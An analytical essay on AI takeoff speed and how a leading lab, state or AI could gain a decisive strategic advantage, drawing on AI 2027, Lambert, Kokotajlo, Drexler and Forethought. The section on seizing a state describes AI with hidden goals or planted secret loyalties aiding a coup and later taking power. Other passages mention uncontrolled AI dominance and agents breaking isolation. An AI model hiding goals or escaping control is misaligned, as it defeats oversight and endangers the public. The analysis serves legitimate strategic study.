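*AI 2027* gave a speed-up of 1.5 for software progress in early 2026, whereas the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from METR is for overall progress. That corresponds to about 2.4 for software if chips and algorithms matter equally. At the bottom of METR's range, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. So even a pessimistic reading of METR's evidence puts Anthropic at the scenario's early-2026 figure by October, some months late.

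The December 2025 model corrected real errors in the old model and lowered the expected help from AI before full coding automation, but its estimate of that help proved less accurate than the old one. Forecasts had already begun to move back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, which is close to the original date. They had several explanations for the model's failure but no firm conclusion. The larger speed-ups in *AI 2027*, from 5-fold to 2,000-fold, depend on milestones that nobody had reached, so the events of 2026 didn't test them.

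Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, was an early critic of the scenario. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he called its speed-ups very unlikely. He argued that benchmark scores rise quickly because companies treat the tests as training goals and buy data that looks practically identical to them. A 100-fold speed-up would require research to be limited only by coding and computing efficiency, but it also depends heavily on intuition about messy data. In one of Lambert's own projects, a small set of instruction data unexpectedly improved a model's mathematics, which nobody could have found by optimising a score. He also doubted that companies short of chips would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of them. He expected a great deal of progress without an obvious acceleration.

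A reader who thought a software-only explosion likely replied that *AI 2027* already allowed for much of this. In the scenario, fully automated coding gives only a fivefold speed-up, and people working without AI help would need several more years to automate the rest of research. The reader's own guess for the speed-up was threefold. On this reading, the disagreement was about the size of that speed-up and the time needed to automate the rest of research, not about whether research is messy.

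METR's finding counts against Lambert's prediction, at least for Anthropic. But the public evidence for the finding comes from benchmarks, so his warning about training for tests applies to it too. Lambert has since moved closer to part of the scenario. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agreed that models would be superhuman at engineering large clusters of chips within a few years, which covers much of what a superhuman coder does. He still expected this to make experiments easier without making the models dramatically different.

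Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after coding is automated. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert observes that a researcher can get large gains from three or four agents, but that only some people can use 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI models to have the same problem when they direct other agents. Choosing useful tasks requires research taste, which the AI Futures Project also treats as decisive, but Lambert expects it to improve much more slowly than the project does.

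In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) also argues that San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies alarm, and recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive when expected. The step from incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in to predictions of human extinction felt "very religious" to him. Amplified alarm is a good reason to discount polls of staff at the leading companies, but it can't explain a faster rise in benchmark scores.

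### Why the same evidence supports different models

At a workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on, participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind. The report describes four of these models. In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of research and raises productivity 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold, removing bottlenecks as it goes. In the fizzle model, AI also does a growing share, but the extra research yields too little to sustain further gains. In the Amdahl's law model, some tasks resist automation and limit overall progress. In the expanding pie model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human work, though that progress may be very fast.

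A doubling of research speed is compatible with all four. For example, if people must still do a third of the old work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to threefold at most. A company that has doubled its research speed can't tell from that number alone whether it is approaching a threefold limit or will eventually reach a 1,000-fold speed-up.

New evidence often fails to settle whether progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain why unfavorable results are temporary. When the workshop met in July 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once they were fixed. A rise in the share of tasks that are automated is also open to both readings. It could show growing feedback, or it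 could show that AI is finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and check and will soon reach the harder ones. Toner and colleagues concluded that it might be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

Some observations would still favour one model over another. The fizzle model would gain support if AI did more of the research every quarter but algorithmic progress slowed, despite steady growth in computing for experiments. Amdahl's law would look right if the same few human tasks held up research through several generations of better AI models. An expanding pie would seem more likely if people kept moving to kinds of work that hadn't existed a year before. The report recommends tracking such new tasks.

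Some workshop participants thought that AI able to automate AI research would be good at almost everything else too. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each field outside AI. In that case, AI companies could fully automate their research long before world output, the measure used in Christiano's test, changed much. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data new models need to learn an unfamiliar task, and whether this amount falls as automation increases. A steep fall would make a long lag between automated research and wider effects less likely.

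The report arranges research abilities as a ladder, from engineering to running experiments, then proposing ideas, then setting strategy. It reports no known benchmarks for the top two rungs and expects little data on progress there until shortly before full automation, so the most useful evidence may come late. As a partial substitute, it suggests timing how long AI takes to climb from each of the lower rungs to the next.

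## Gradual acceleration and decisive strategic advantage

A company that automates its research a few months before its rivals could be far ahead by the time they start. It might then be able to dominate them, even if its own progress included no sudden jumps. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this advantage without ever using it. The actor might be a company, a state, an alliance or an AI system that nobody controls. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the actor must also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

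Bostrom argues that a single project is more likely to dominate if the takeoff is short compared with the usual gap between competitors, which is often a few months or years. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the second project begins. It can then use its temporary lead to stop anyone from catching up. If the takeoff lasts decades, many projects will be going through it at once.

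A distributed takeoff seems to block this argument. When many projects advance together and learn from one another, the second-best system is only slightly worse than the best. On Hanson's view, one project could get far ahead only by out-innovating all the others combined. Even then, the others could join forces against it.

### Kokotajlo's argument for modest leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

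Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. By that estimate, a 30-year lead would probably have been enough for conquest in the industrial era, although no country ever had one over all the others. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the argument goes, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage, and gaps of that length between technology projects are common.

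The leader can also stay ahead while doing less research than the rest of the world combined. If its rivals publish 900 findings, and it makes 100 and keeps them secret, it can use all 1,000 while they can use only 900. Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, even if research became far faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

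Kokotajlo later identified a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example, the 100 secret findings give a six-month lead over a rival that gains 200 findings a year, but only an 18-day lead over one that gains 2,000. If everyone speeds up, a leader needs many more secrets to stay the same number of months ahead.

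A leader that does all its own research gets those extra secrets automatically, because its work speeds up too. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Shared research is like a wind that pushes both cars. If the wind provides nine tenths of the acceleration, the distance grows slightly and the time gap shrinks greatly.

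Kokotajlo concluded that a more distributed takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely, but still thought that one company could probably gain one by doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start. The 30% figure is a guess, and the correction is more useful because it makes the outcome depend on how much research stays private. Leading companies kept some research private in 2026, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

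### A constant lag and a growing gap

The distinction between time and progress also explains how a short lag can become a large gap. Suppose a leader automates enough research to move at four times the old pace, while a follower three months behind continues at the old pace. When the follower reaches the same threshold three months later, the leader has made another 12 months of old-pace progress. The lag is still three months, but the gap in ability has quadrupled.

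If the follower can buy research services that double its pace, it arrives after 1.5 months, when the leader is only six months of old-pace progress ahead. In general:

gap when the follower arrives = original gap × (leader's pace ÷ follower's pace)

| Follower's pace before the threshold | Time it takes to arrive | Leader's remaining lead, in old-pace progress |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 12 months |
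| Twice the old pace | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| Four times the old pace | about 3 weeks | 3 months |

Once both move at four times the old pace, the gap stays the same until the leader speeds up again. After a second fourfold acceleration, the three-month lag in the first row would equal 48 months of progress at the old pace. At twice the old pace, roughly what METR measured at Anthropic, a three-month lag equals six months of progress at the old pace if the follower hasn't sped up at all.

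The length of the lead in calendar time still matters because it limits how long the leader alone has each new ability. In the first row, the follower gains every ability three months after the leader. Three months may be long enough to break into a rival's computers, but it is very little time to build an army.

Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that no particular level of AI confers supremacy on whoever reaches it a week early. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that a leader at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep rough parity with their own projects. That is true only if they keep up in capability, and the follower in the first row falls further behind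 in capability even though its time lag doesn't grow.

Some people expect a small lead to be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. It also quotes a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. There was little sign of this by May 2026, when even models with published weights were only months behind the best models.

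### Drexler on capability and defence

In section 31 of his report, Drexler separates two ideas that discussions of superintelligence often merge. A "supercapability" is an ability enormous by present standards. A "superpower", in Bostrom's sense, is an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so only one actor can have it at a time. If ten companies all have AI that hacks better than any person, each has a supercapability but none has a superpower.

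This is a good reply to the assumption that superhuman AI automatically brings dominance. It is little help in judging how likely dominance is, and Drexler concedes in the same section that automated AI research could open a large gap between first and second place. A large advantage in hacking, strategy, persuasion, technology or economic production could then be decisive. The leader in the lag example might hold such an advantage for three months at a time, or continuously if the gap kept growing.

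In Section 32, Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live safely alongside powerful AI agents that don't share its values. Teams of AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences, using simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. Defenders would install the best defences early, with ample resources. They would then watch for anyone gathering the physical means for an attack, and step in if necessary. He expects services with superhuman abilities to exist before such agents do, which would give defenders time to prepare.

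The plan depends on what Drexler calls "unopposed preparation". Suppose defenders need six months to install their defences once they have AI good enough to design them, and they get that AI three months after the leader. The leader then has a nine-month window to attack. If it gives defenders its model on the first day, the window shrinks to six months. To eliminate that window, defenders need access before the AI is good enough to mount the attack. A leader that wants to dominate has no reason to give them that access, so the plan works much better against a rogue AI agent than against the company or state that owns the best AI.

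The balance between attack and defence also depends on the kind of attack. Chan and colleagues expect both to speed up together in computer security, because both are mostly digital. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Even successful defences would raise a problem of power, because whoever ran them would need wide surveillance and the means to stop anyone who looked dangerous. Those are a large part of what a world government would need. Drexler says the services should be impartial, but acknowledges that the idea raises constitutional questions he can't explore there.

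### Copying a leader with more chips

A follower can shrink the gap by copying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Neither advantage had produced a lasting gap in capability, because the technology spread quickly.

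But people still did most of the research in those years. When AI does it, more chips also mean more researchers, so a country with far more chips might find it easier to stay ahead during a takeoff than before.

A follower can close a gap of any size overnight by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level stops determined attacks by the best-equipped states, and they put AI companies at about level two or three. In the lag example, a follower that stole the leader's model on reaching the threshold would gain 12 months of progress in a day. But with a tenth as many chips, it could run only a tenth as many copies, so it would start to fall behind again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage could make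 any advantage short-lived. For a single theft, that seems right only if the thief also has enough chips to use the stolen model.

### Turning research into physical power

A leader's rivals still have their own factories, land and armies, however good the leader's AI is. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone.

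If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. AI and robots could break this pattern by letting an economy turn its output directly into more workers, so that a bigger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose one bloc produces 60% of world output and another produces 40%. They don't trade or copy each other, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its output. When the larger bloc has doubled its output, it produces 67% of the total. Its share rises to 86% after tenfold growth and 98% after hundredfold growth.

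A country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else in this way, because the others can trade among themselves and grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of it. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would pass 70%.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. Stopping the spread would be difficult because most of the world's factories and workers are abroad. An American AI system might be most profitable when teaching German workers to build better robots in German factories, but Germany would then have the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. US government policy in early 2026 also favored spreading technology,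 at least in part. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes "establishing global dominance through technology exports", but a country trying to outgrow the world would have to withhold many of those exports.

Secrecy might get easier as AI replaces human staff. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong reader argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once no humans on a project knew its secrets, and that stopping AI systems from leaking wouldn't be hard. The Hugging Face break-in is a reason to doubt that AI leaks would be easy to stop, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

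A single company would have a much harder task. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that starts with $1 trillion of robots and factories would need between eight and nine doublings to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, it has nine months before a rival catches up in AI, so its capital has to double every month. With only the three months of the lag example, its capital would have to double about every ten days. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches people, and at that rate overtaking the world would take almost nine years. Forethought has since become less sceptical that a company could do it in time, because by that stage the company might have AI that had already been through a software explosion.

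### Seizing a state from within

A company or a small group could avoid this race by taking control of a state that already has factories and an army. Kokotajlo found that Christiano considered a decisive advantage plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He had pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than through war.

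Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people might use AI to seize power. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them, a leader could make the replacements loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could also order its AI to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to later models, including some that the army uses. A few people with exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy could also use it against everyone else.

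None of these routes requires having more power than the rest of the world. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so automating part of an army might be enough. A leading company could also extend its lead in the meantime by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for rules that hold them back.

The report presents scenarios, not forecasts, and they assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Researchers had shown that a model can hide a goal until it gets a chance to act on it, but this falls far short of showing that a secret loyalty could survive years of military testing. The plotters would also have to control their own AI. Forethought notes that AI with hidden goals might help with a coup and later seize power itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a rapid intelligence explosion makes this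 kind of failure more likely. If it happened, no person or state would end up with the advantage.

A distributed takeoff gives only partial protection against a coup. Forethought considers the danger greatest with a single leading project but still serious with several equally capable ones. Separate suppliers can check one another's work, and Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from more than one. But if hundreds of services run on the same model, a secret loyalty in that model could affect them all.

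### Deterrence, sabotage and alliances

A country that leads in both AI and economic output still can't safely dictate terms to a rival that can destroy its cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically superior states. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, considers a first strike that destroys 95% of an enemy's weapons. If the enemy had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive, and few leaders would risk that.

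Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Rendall and colleagues list the methods that worry analysts, such as finding submarines and mobile launchers or building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence designed them. The attacker has the harder job because it must succeed almost perfectly the first time and can't rehearse the whole attack. Nuclear deterrence is therefore probably the strongest obstacle to one country dominating the others, but it doesn't protect states that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies, or prevent a coup.

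Rivals may also act before the leader has an advantage. Patell and Guest argue that fear alone could lead a state to attack, even if a decisive advantage were impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to turn this threat into deterrence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the plan, states would sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, using covert operations, cyberattacks or missiles, so nobody would expect to succeed by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could do more than delay progress, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without the large data centres that make easy targets.

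Gradual acceleration gives rivals months or years of warning in which to prepare sabotage, but the sabotage is harder to time because no single event makes it clear that they have to act. In the lag example, a government that tracked only release dates would see a steady three-month lag while the gap in ability quadrupled.

The leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest point out that rivals have reason to doubt such a promise, because a state with overwhelming power would gain far more by breaking its word than it would today, and because its government or that government's aims may change. But an imperfect promise may be enough to dissuade rivals from war if they are unsure that an advantage is possible or expect it to be temporary.

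Followers can also pool their research. Suppose a leader makes 30 secret findings a year and each of seven rivals makes 10. If the rivals share with one another but not with the leader, each overtakes the leader if it receives more than 20 of the other six rivals' 60 findings in usable form. Kokotajlo expected such alliances to be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That may matter less when AI agents do the research and exchange results through shared databases, but the rivals would still have to trust one another with their secrets.

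An alliance strong enough to stop one company or country may itself become dominant. According to Forethought, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and their chip export controls are a limited form of the blocking they would need to outgrow other countries. Members might hesitate to go further for fear that part of the alliance would later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might overcome this fear.

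A country could also gain an advantage from its companies without their forming an alliance. A dozen American companies might go through the takeoff within weeks of one another, so that none could dominate the rest, while the United States as a whole moved far ahead of other countries. Its government could buy the most useful capabilities from several of them without owning any of the companies. Other governments might treat the companies as a single power anyway. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Competition between suppliers would then protect American companies from one another but protect China much less.
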